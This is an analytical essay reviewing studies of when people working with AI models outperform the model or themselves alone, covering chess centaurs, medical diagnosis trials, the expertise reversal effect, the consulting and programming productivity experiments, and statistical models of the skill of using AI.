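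As recently as 2017, Edwards could win by finding opening ideas that engines had missed. He thinks stronger engines based on neural networks ended that, leaving slow manoeuvring as perhaps humans' main hope of winning. In one game in the final, he planned to build pressure slowly and spent 37 moves forcing his opponent to advance a single pawn. The next stage would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw, so he tried something else, but the game was still drawn.

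*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by late 2025, about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws. Organisers planned to test a scoring system that distinguishes between draws, to separate players who would otherwise tie. Whatever people still add rarely changes who wins, but the draw rate alone doesn't prove that they add nothing, because two excellent human-engine teams would draw, as would two excellent engines.

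### Knowing which partner to trust

A weaker partner can still be useful if someone knows when to follow its suggestions. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) tested this with simulated teams. One partner was Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a person rated about 1900. The other was Leela, an engine that had learned by playing against itself. When they suggested different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish.

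When Maia and Leela were of similar strength, Maia scored 40% alone and Leela 35%. Adding a manager, a strong chess engine that chose between their moves, raised the team's score to 48%. Making the manager much stronger raised the score only to about 50%. At its strongest, the manager would have scored 94% by playing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it may have chosen moves that Maia and Leela could not follow up.

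A manager trained only on game outcomes, without seeing the suggested moves, did better still, reaching 54%. In this case, learning when each partner tended to do well helped more than being a far better chess player. But the trained manager also learned some chess, since it focused more on pieces under attack, so the experiment doesn't completely separate knowledge of the partners from knowledge of the game.

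The researchers also paired Maia with stronger and stronger versions of Leela. With the first of these, both managers still improved on Leela alone, but the chess expert now did better than the trained manager. In the two most unequal teams, neither manager did better than Leela alone.

An "oracle" that could simulate how the game would continue still achieved large gains with those teams by using Maia's suggestions at a small number of important moments. No real manager could do this, because it would have to know exactly how the opponent would reply. A weaker partner can therefore still have something to contribute even after people can no longer tell when to use it. The experiment involved no people, though, and Maia could not prepare an opening, question an engine's evaluation or take longer over a difficult position.

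### From chess to open-ended work

Chess gives good reason to doubt that the people who are best at a task alone will also be best at it with AI. The ranking is most likely to change when the machine takes over the skill it was based on. In chess, an engine can choose the moves entirely by itself. Krakowski and colleagues warn that machines may not replace human skill so completely elsewhere. Their example is perfumers, who still work alongside data scientists because a machine cannot smell a fragrance or predict the emotion it will cause. Where a model takes over only part of the work, expertise in the rest should keep its value.

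Evidence about the human share can go out of date quickly. Working with chess engines, Cramton and Stephen beat the best machines of 2005, but the same method would add little to an engine twenty years later. If a study finds that people improve on a model's work, a better model could reverse that finding even if the people are just as skilled as before.

The size of the human share in chess is harder to apply to language models. A chess position contains nearly everything the engine needs. Someone using a language model has to decide what the problem is, put it into words and notice what they have left out, so their skill at using the model can make more difference. Researchers have begun to measure this skill directly. Chess players also get a numerical evaluation of every move and a clear result within hours, while a biologist or programmer may not discover for weeks that a plausible answer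 was wrong.

Nearly all correspondence chess games end in draws, because once both sides play well enough, a better move no longer changes the result. Open-ended work has no obvious equivalent, since a clearer report or a more reliable experiment is still worth having. People could keep improving such work after a model had overtaken them on average, provided they could tell which of their changes were improvements.

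## When does a person improve on a machine's answer, and when make it worse?

A person who checks a machine's work improves it if their changes correct more answers than they spoil. Engineers studied how people oversee machines in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. In *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) named two mistakes people make. Misuse is relying on automation too much, for instance by no longer monitoring an autopilot. Disuse is relying on it too little. False alarms often cause disuse, because operators learn to ignore or switch off a warning that is usually wrong. Many researchers now use the terms overreliance and underreliance, which avoids confusion with the other sense of misuse, using a model to do harm.

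Automation bias is the tendency to over-trust an automated system's suggestions and discount evidence against them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing the drug that the software recommends when the patient has mentioned an allergy to it. Overlooking a dangerous interaction because no warning appeared is an error of omission.

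### Counting the overrides

Suppose a model answers a fraction a of cases correctly, and the operator overrides it in a fraction o of cases, replacing its answer with their own. A fraction f of those overrides turn a wrong answer into a right one, and a fraction b turn a right answer into a wrong one. The overrides add o × f to the score and subtract o × b, so the pair scores a + o(f − b).

Suppose the model is right in 90% of cases (a) and the operator overrides 20% of its answers (o). Of those overrides, 15% fix a wrong answer (f) and 45% spoil a right one (b). The pair then scores 90% + 20% × (15% − 45%) = 84%. In 100 cases, the operator overrides 20 answers, fixing three wrong ones and spoiling nine right ones. The other eight overrides don't change the score, because they replace a right answer with another right one or a wrong answer with another wrong one. A manager who hears only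 that the operator corrected three of the model's ten errors will think the human check is working.

The pair beats the model when f is greater than b. If the model is the stronger partner, a pair that beats it also beats the person, which is enough for synergy. On a yes-or-no question, every override either fixes an answer or spoils one, so the operator must be right in more than half of their overrides for the pair to beat the model. This gets harder as models improve. If a model answers 99 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the operator overrides 20 of its answers, at most one override can fix an error. The other 19 would spoil correct answers, so the pair would score 81% at best.

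Overreliance cannot pull the pair's score below the model's own score, a, because an operator who accepts every answer scores exactly a. It can, however, pull the pair below what the person would have scored alone. If the pair scores below the model, the operator must have overridden too many right answers, provided the operator received the same answers that the model gave when tested by itself. This condition often fails in a conversation, because the model's answers depend on what the person types.

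### What makes an override worth making

An operator can fix more of a model's answers if the two don't tend to be wrong in the same cases. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and models were more accurate than people or models alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. This shows that people can add something to a model's diagnoses, but not that a lone doctor could, because deciding by oneself when to overrule a model is harder than pooling many diagnoses.

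Operators can also fix answers when they have information the model doesn't. A nurse may know that the thermometer on her ward reads half a degree high, or that a patient always says he feels fine. This knowledge improves only the answers it applies to, so she needs to leave the model's other answers alone.

This ability to tell when the model is wrong keeps b low. In Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess simulations, a manager that had learned when each partner tended to do well could be more useful than a much stronger player. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment with human participants in which two different tasks had the same interface, the same participant pool and the same AI accuracy of 73%.

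| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the formula, o(f − b) was −4 points for hotel reviews and +17 points for birds, out of a possible 27. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. This is plausible, since knowing the right answer can help someone notice a wrong one, but the experiment did not test it directly.

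### The average across many experiments

The same paper is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were not generative.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. This gain is called augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. But the pair did worse by 0.23 than whichever partner was better alone, so on average there was no synergy, which would require the pair to beat both partners.

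| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit human-AI pairs because it combines parts that need insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance.

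Which partner is stronger matters more than the type of task. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so more pairs should now fall into the bottom row of the table. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, updated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers with 1,955 results. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is not clear that pairs have got worse relative to the better partner.

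That shortfall comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers measure the model alone. It shrinks to 0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments. It may also be slightly exaggerated, because the baseline is the higher of two imprecise scores, which tends to be a little too high. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the models in it will be well behind those of late 2026.

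The update found more synergy where people and AI did different parts of the task. People also improved more when the AI gave explanations, which had made no detectable difference in 2024. These patterns come from comparing different experiments, and the researchers treat them as ideas to test.

### Physicians who did no better with GPT-4

Medicine has some of the best evidence on where a model's advantage gets lost. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 American physicians in late 2023 and gave them an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps. All could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. Graders did not know which answers came from which group.

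The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians used the model in all 22 sessions with a surviving transcript, so the result doesn't seem to come from their ignoring it. Inexperience may have played a part, since more than half of the participants had used a language model less than once a month. Those who had used one more often gained 5 points from the model and the others gained nothing, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differed.

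Perhaps the physicians asked poor questions, stuck too closely to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test any of them. These explanations would also call for different remedies. Asking poor questions lowers a because the model gives worse answers, while dismissing correct suggestions raises b because the physician spoils good ones.

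*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a related trial, gave 92 physicians open-ended questions about how to manage a patient, and those with GPT-4 did score higher than those without. This agrees with the meta-analysis, which found better results for open-ended tasks. But the two trials used different cases and questions, so they are weak evidence that the type of task made the difference.

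### Changing the interface

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused the six cases and scoring scheme from Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial, but changed how physicians worked with the model. The 70 participants pasted the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis before giving their own. Others answered first, pasted in their answers along with the case, and then decided whether to revise them. The model summarised where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each diagnosis.

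Physicians averaged 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without it. The model alone averaged 87%. Physicians using the model came close to its score but did not exceed it, so the new interface produced augmentation but still no synergy.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who consulted the model second, not from a separate control group. Some of these physicians' 7-point improvement may therefore come from looking at the case again. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They were revising their own answers instead of the model's, but the same arithmetic applies.

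The researchers had instructed the model, when giving a second opinion, to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggest that it did not. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had already received them and in 3% when it had not. A model that repeats the physician's ideas is less likely to catch the physician's errors. An interface can avoid this by withholding the person's answer until the model has given its own.

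### Training the doctors

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on another trial, in which 58 physicians in Pakistan averaged 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it. The model alone scored about 83%, 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. According to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, all the participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes.

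The trial cannot show how much the training contributed to the difference from Goh and colleagues' result, because both groups of physicians received it. The unaided physicians also scored far lower than the American ones, which left more room for improvement. Measuring the effect of training would require giving the same model to trained and untrained physicians.

The physicians still outperformed the model in 31% of cases. The lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, said that these cases involved warning signs and context that the model seemed to have missed. If the physicians had kept their own judgement in those cases and accepted the model's in the rest, they would have beaten it comfortably.

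Bad advice from a model can mislead even people trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course in AI. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations on six cases, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians did so, so the errors probably lowered those physicians' scores even more.

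The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also included far more errors than a good model would normally make on such cases. Deferring to a model will usually serve a physician well if the model is right nine times in ten, but will do great damage if it is wrong half the time.

Results across the medical trials vary too much to predict what would happen in a particular hospital. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria by June 2025. In the two that reported combined scores for diagnosis and management, using a model raised scores by an average of 4.9 points, but the researchers would expect a new study's result to fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41.

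### Members of the public

People without medical training face a harder version of the same problem, because they may not know which details matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Participants had to decide what kind of care to seek and name conditions that might explain the symptoms.

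| | Models alone | People with a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | At most 34.5% | 47.0% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | At most 44.2% | No worse than with a model |

The figures for models alone are averages across the three models. People with a model did worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, so they didn't show even augmentation, unlike the novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology tests.

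The conversations show where information was lost. Some users left out important symptoms, and the models sometimes misread what users wrote. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of its conversations, well below its success rate when it received the whole scenario. Many users then left the condition out of their final answer even though the model had suggested it. Roughly half of the loss therefore occurred before the model gave a useful answer and half afterwards.

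The override formula describes only the second half. The first half depends on how accurate the model's answers are for this particular user, and that accuracy may be much lower than the model's benchmark score. If the model misses a diagnosis because nobody mentioned the patient's shoulder pain, teaching people to trust the model more would not recover it.

### Who wrote the case?

A score for a model "alone" on a written case partly reflects human work. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors had interviewed and examined real patients, and other people had summarized the findings. The researchers chose six cases from 105 and replaced some telltale medical terms with ordinary descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash". They also refined the model's prompt over several attempts. Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not support letting models diagnose patients without a doctor,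 because the trial did not test interviewing or collecting data.

This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 could have replaced the physicians. It does not explain why the physicians scored 76% and the model 92%, because both had the same written cases. But the physicians did not have the researchers' prompt, so the comparison is between physicians and researchers as users of GPT-4, as well as between a person and a machine.

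Newer tests use less tidy material. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that a model outperformed physicians when working from unedited electronic records of real emergency department patients. This makes it less likely that models succeed only because someone has cleaned up the case. But someone still had to take the patient's pulse, decide which tests to order and write down the results, and a model reading the record benefits from that work.

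Researchers can deal with this by stating exactly what input the model received and who prepared it. They can also score the model on more than one version of the input, such as a doctor's summary and a patient's own description, to show how much the preparation contributed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tests a model that makes suggestions aloud while physicians are still questioning a simulated patient. The physician's questions therefore affect what information the model receives, and the model's suggestions can affect what the physician asks next.

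## Do beginners or experts gain more from help?

Most studies find that help, whether from a teacher or an AI system, benefits beginners more than experts. Some find the reverse, and in a few the help left one group worse off. Research on teaching produced an explanation for such reversals before chatbots existed, but it applies only partly to AI.

### When guidance gets in the way

The expertise reversal effect is the finding that instruction that helps beginners can fail to help people who already know the subject, or can hold them back. The educational psychologists Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Paul Chandler and John Sweller described it in a 2003 review. They explain it through working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about and can take in only a few new items at once. Knowledge in long-term memory lets people get around this limit by treating many items as one. For example,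 an experienced driver can take in a roundabout as a single item, while a learner has to attend to each car, arrow and lane separately.

Beginners have no stored knowledge to help them organise a new problem. A good explanation organises it for them and leaves working memory free for learning. People who already have that knowledge get the same information from both memory and the explanation, and spend effort checking that the two agree. Researchers call this kind of needless effort extraneous load. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that this load can leave too little working memory for the thinking that learning requires.

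Kalyuga, Sweller and Chandler (2000), in *Incorporating learner experience into the design of multimedia instruction*, observed the reversal as trade apprentices gained experience. The apprentices were learning to use industrial machinery from a diagram. Each got the diagram alone or with a written explanation, a spoken explanation, or both. At first, the spoken explanation worked better than the written one, and the diagram alone was the hardest to understand. After two training sessions, the spoken explanation had lost its advantage. After a further session, the researchers compared it directly with the diagram alone, and the apprentices who had only the diagram did better. By then the apprentices could read such diagrams unaided, and those who heard the explanation could not easily ignore it.

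A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, summarised in Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge scored 0.505 standard deviations higher with more support, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge scored 0.428 standard deviations higher with less. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with strong support would outscore about 69% of beginners with weak support, and the average advanced learner with weak support would outscore about 67% of advanced learners with strong support. Extra support therefore harmed advanced learners rather than just failing to help them. The effect was largest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities.

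The Chartered College of Teaching notes that "expertise" in these studies means narrow knowledge of a particular task, well short of professional mastery. An apprentice can count as an expert after a few training sessions, so the studies are an unreliable guide to how a surgeon or a virologist would respond to help.

### Learning and performing with help

The teaching experiments measured what people could do without help after a lesson, whereas uplift studies measure what people can do with help. One can improve while the other gets worse.

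In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI. All the students then took an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had practised without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127% and made little difference to exam scores. If the study had measured only practice scores, both chatbots would have appeared to help.

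For judging misuse, performance with the model's help is usually the right measure, because an attacker can still use the model during the attack. The expertise reversal effect is a reason to expect that experts might gain less from a model, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much less. The apprentices' lessons were correct, so the effect also doesn't account for the possibility that a model's answers are wrong, which matters a great deal with AI.

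### Workplaces where the less skilled gained more

In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents. The agents' company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. During live chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore.

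Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant was trained on past conversations, with extra weight given to those of the company's best agents, so its suggestions could teach newcomers what top agents already knew but were much less useful to the top agents. The agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, because they stayed faster than before even when outages stopped its suggestions. Assisted performance and learning improved together here, unlike in the Turkish school.

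Management consultants showed a similar pattern on some tasks. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues report a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 was good at these tasks. The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. The researchers had designed this case so GPT-4 would get it wrong when given the instructions and files. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

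| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: standard deviation of quality | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants who scored in the bottom half on the first task improved most with GPT-4, though the top half improved too. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI may narrow the gap between skill levels. They also cite an experiment by Choi and Schwarcz in which weak students did far better on law school exams with AI, while strong students did worse.

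In the brand case, consultants with AI were less likely to be right than those without it, but their recommendations were more persuasive, even when only the wrong ones are compared. The introduction to prompting seems to have made matters worse, although the gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. Consultants who had been at the firm for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right, but that figure pools people with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether newer consultants were more easily misled by the model's output.

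### Workplaces where the more skilled gained more

Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, comparing those given a GPT-4-based business adviser over WhatsApp with a control group. They could not detect an average effect on business performance. Owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand gained about 15%, while those who had been doing poorly lost about 8%.

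A support agent soon sees whether the reply they chose solved the customer's problem, while a shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales may get ten sensible-sounding suggestions, have money for only one, and wait months to find out whether it was the right one. Choosing well takes business sense that the more successful owners presumably already had. This explanation is plausible, but splitting owners by past performance also splits them by savings, location and luck.

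### Experienced programmers who slowed down

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation group METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had demanding standards. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

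Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Economists predicted savings of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The programmers' mistaken estimates help explain how they could lose time. Nobody had to use AI on any task, so a programmer who knew when it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks checking and cleaning up its output. They also had unwritten knowledge of their projects, such as which odd-looking line had to stay to keep older software working.

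The programmers rated their familiarity with many of the tasks before the coin flip, and AI slowed them down more on the familiar ones. One programmer, who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a set of changes), estimated that AI had saved three hours. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a codebase, thought the AI had no chance of doing better there. Comparing tasks by familiarity comes closest to the narrow sense of expertise in the teaching studies, because the same person can be a beginner at one task and an expert at the next. Becker and colleagues call the evidence moderate, and they have ratings for only the second half of the tasks.

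### The follow-up and the missing programmers

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

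The returning programmers seem to have gone from losing time with AI to saving it, but METR considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much AI now helps. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI.

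METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work unaided. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing people and tasks. It estimated a speedup of 20%, compared with about 6% in the trial as a whole, but it deliberately used assumptions that favoured a high figure.

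The first trial partly shared this problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the task list excluded work that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended projects, where AI might have saved more time. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to well-defined tasks in familiar code and is a poor estimate of how AI affected these programmers' work as a whole.

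Asking people how much faster AI makes them would avoid the selection effect, but the programmers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR (2026) has since run such a survey, while warning that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

### Why the results conflict

A ceiling on scores is the simplest explanation for small gains among experts, since someone who already scores 95% can gain only five points. It doesn't fit the shoe tasks, where even the consultants with GPT-4 averaged less than 6 out of 10. A ceiling also can't explain a loss, such as the extra time the programmers took.

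Regression to the mean is a more serious problem for the consulting result. A score on a single task is partly luck. People who score in the bottom half have had more bad luck than good, so they tend to improve on the next task even without help, while people in the top half tend to slip. In the shoe experiment, consultants who were a point apart on the first task were only about 0.17 points apart on the main tasks, on average across all three groups. If the bottom half started one point behind the top half, it would appear to gain about 0.83 points more, even if GPT-4 helped everyone equally.

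The published split by skill covers only the consultants who had GPT-4. Showing how much of the convergence would have happened anyway would require the same split for those without AI. The standard deviations in the table are another reason for doubt, since scores were more spread out with GPT-4 than without it. Perhaps the model reduced the differences due to existing skill but added new ones because some consultants used it better than others.

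Regression to the mean cannot explain the Kenyan result, because it would make the weaker businesses look better over time in the control group as well.

The best explanation for most of the conflict is that subject knowledge affects the value of help in two opposite ways. People who know less have more to gain from a correct answer but are less likely to notice a wrong one. Suppose beginners accept all of the model's answers, while experts keep the correct ones and fix half of the wrong ones.

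| Task | Model correct | Beginner, alone → with model | Expert, alone → with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the model | 90% | 40% → 90% | 80% → 95% |
| Misleads the model | 30% | 40% → 30% | 60% → 65% |

Beginners gain 50 points on the first task and lose 10 on the second, while experts gain 15 on the first and 5 on the second. The people are the same in both rows, so a study could find that either group gains more, depending on the task it chose. Real experts are less reliable than the ones in the table. The consultants were doing familiar work, and many still accepted the wrong recommendation.

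How much experts gain also depends on whether the model can supply knowledge they lack. Newcomers could learn the best agents' habits from the support assistant, but the programmers already knew more about their own code than any model from early 2025 could provide. As models improve, there should therefore be fewer tasks on which experts gain nothing. The change among the returning programmers fits this, but they had also had more practice with AI by then.

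The outcome that researchers measure also affects who appears to lose from AI help. The programmers had to satisfy strict reviewers, so the AI's mistakes slowed them down. The consultants could submit a bad recommendation without anyone stopping them. On the brand case, they finished 7 to 11 minutes sooner with GPT-4 but more of them were wrong, so GPT-4 would have appeared to help if researchers had measured only speed.

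It is unclear whether the programmers were slowed down because they were new to the tool. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one programmer who appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. However, a second programmer later reported having had over 100 hours before the trial began, and including that person's tasks reduced the estimated speedup for the most experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show how long practice affects speed.

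Becker and colleagues add that heavy users may get worse at working without AI, which would make the tool look better than it is. Suppose a job takes a programmer ten hours unaided (Y(0) in the notation of potential outcomes) and eight with AI (Y(1)), a saving of 20%. If a year of relying on AI raises Y(0) to 12 hours and leaves Y(1) at eight, the saving rises to 33%, although the programmer works no faster with AI than before.

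### What an average over mixed operators conceals

An average effect near zero can mean that a model does nothing for anyone, or that it helps some people and hurts others by similar amounts. In the Kenya study, a report of only the average would have shown no detectable effect from the adviser. That would have misled the successful owners, and it would have been worse for the struggling ones, who might have concluded that the advice was at least harmless.

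METR's second trial shows that the mix of operators behind an average can also change unintentionally, because people who rely heavily on AI may refuse to join a trial that takes it away. These people could be the operators who matter most for a safety evaluation.

The obvious remedy is to look at each group separately, but this takes many more participants. Suppose a trial has equal numbers of beginners and experts and gives half of each group the model. If scores vary equally within every group, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' gains is twice that of the overall average gain. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many. If a trial needs 200 people to detect the average effect,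 it would need 3,200 to detect the smaller difference.

Few trials are that large, so a trial that finds no significant difference between beginners and experts was often too small to detect one. A safety team worried about one kind of operator will usually learn more by recruiting only that kind, with a control arm of similar people, than by splitting the results of a mixed trial afterwards.

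## How can a study separate skill at using a model from the model's capability?

A trial that recruits only one kind of user shows what a model adds for that kind of user. If the participants do badly with the model, the trial doesn't show whether the model was weak or they used it poorly. To distinguish the two, researchers have to vary the person and the model separately. Two groups have done this with large samples. One estimated each person's skill statistically, and the other ran prompts written for an old model on a newer one.

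### A separate score for working with AI

The 667 people in the study by Riedl and Weidmann solved reasoning problems with and without a model. In the simplest version of item response theory, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the person's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty it is 73%, and at two units it is 88%. This is the same as setting the log-odds of success equal to θ − β. Unlike a plain percentage, the estimate of θ doesn't penalise someone for having been given harder questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab uses the same notation for benchmarks, where θ is the ability of an AI model instead of a person.

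Riedl and Weidmann give each person another ability, κ, for solving problems with AI. The idea can be simplified to two lines:

- Alone: log-odds of success = θ − β
- With model m: log-odds of success = κ + α(m) − β

Here α(m) is what the model contributes for an average user. Suppose two people working alone each get half of a set of equally hard questions right, so they have the same θ. With the same model, one gets 62% right and the other 82%. The difference must come from κ, which is one unit higher for the second person.

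According to Riedl and Weidmann, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised people's success rate by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells a tool for assessing how people work with AI, gives the models' solo scores and the score of people working with Llama. Together, these figures imply that people scored about 55% alone and 84% with GPT-4o.

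| | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 39% | 71% | 32 points |
| Person with model | 78% | About 84% | About 6 points |

Both pairs did better than either partner alone, unlike most pairs in the meta-analyses. GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank to about a fifth of its size once people were involved. This is partly because scores near 100% have less room to differ, but the gap also shrank on the log-odds scale, from 1.3 to 0.4. People made up for much of what the weaker model lacked. A prediction based on the benchmark scores of how much these users would gain by switching to GPT-4o would therefore have been about five times too high.

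People who did worse alone gained the most from AI, but stronger solvers still scored highest with it. The blog post's title therefore overstates the evidence. Riedl and Weidmann found that two abilities predict the data better than one, but the two can still be positively correlated, as height and weight are.

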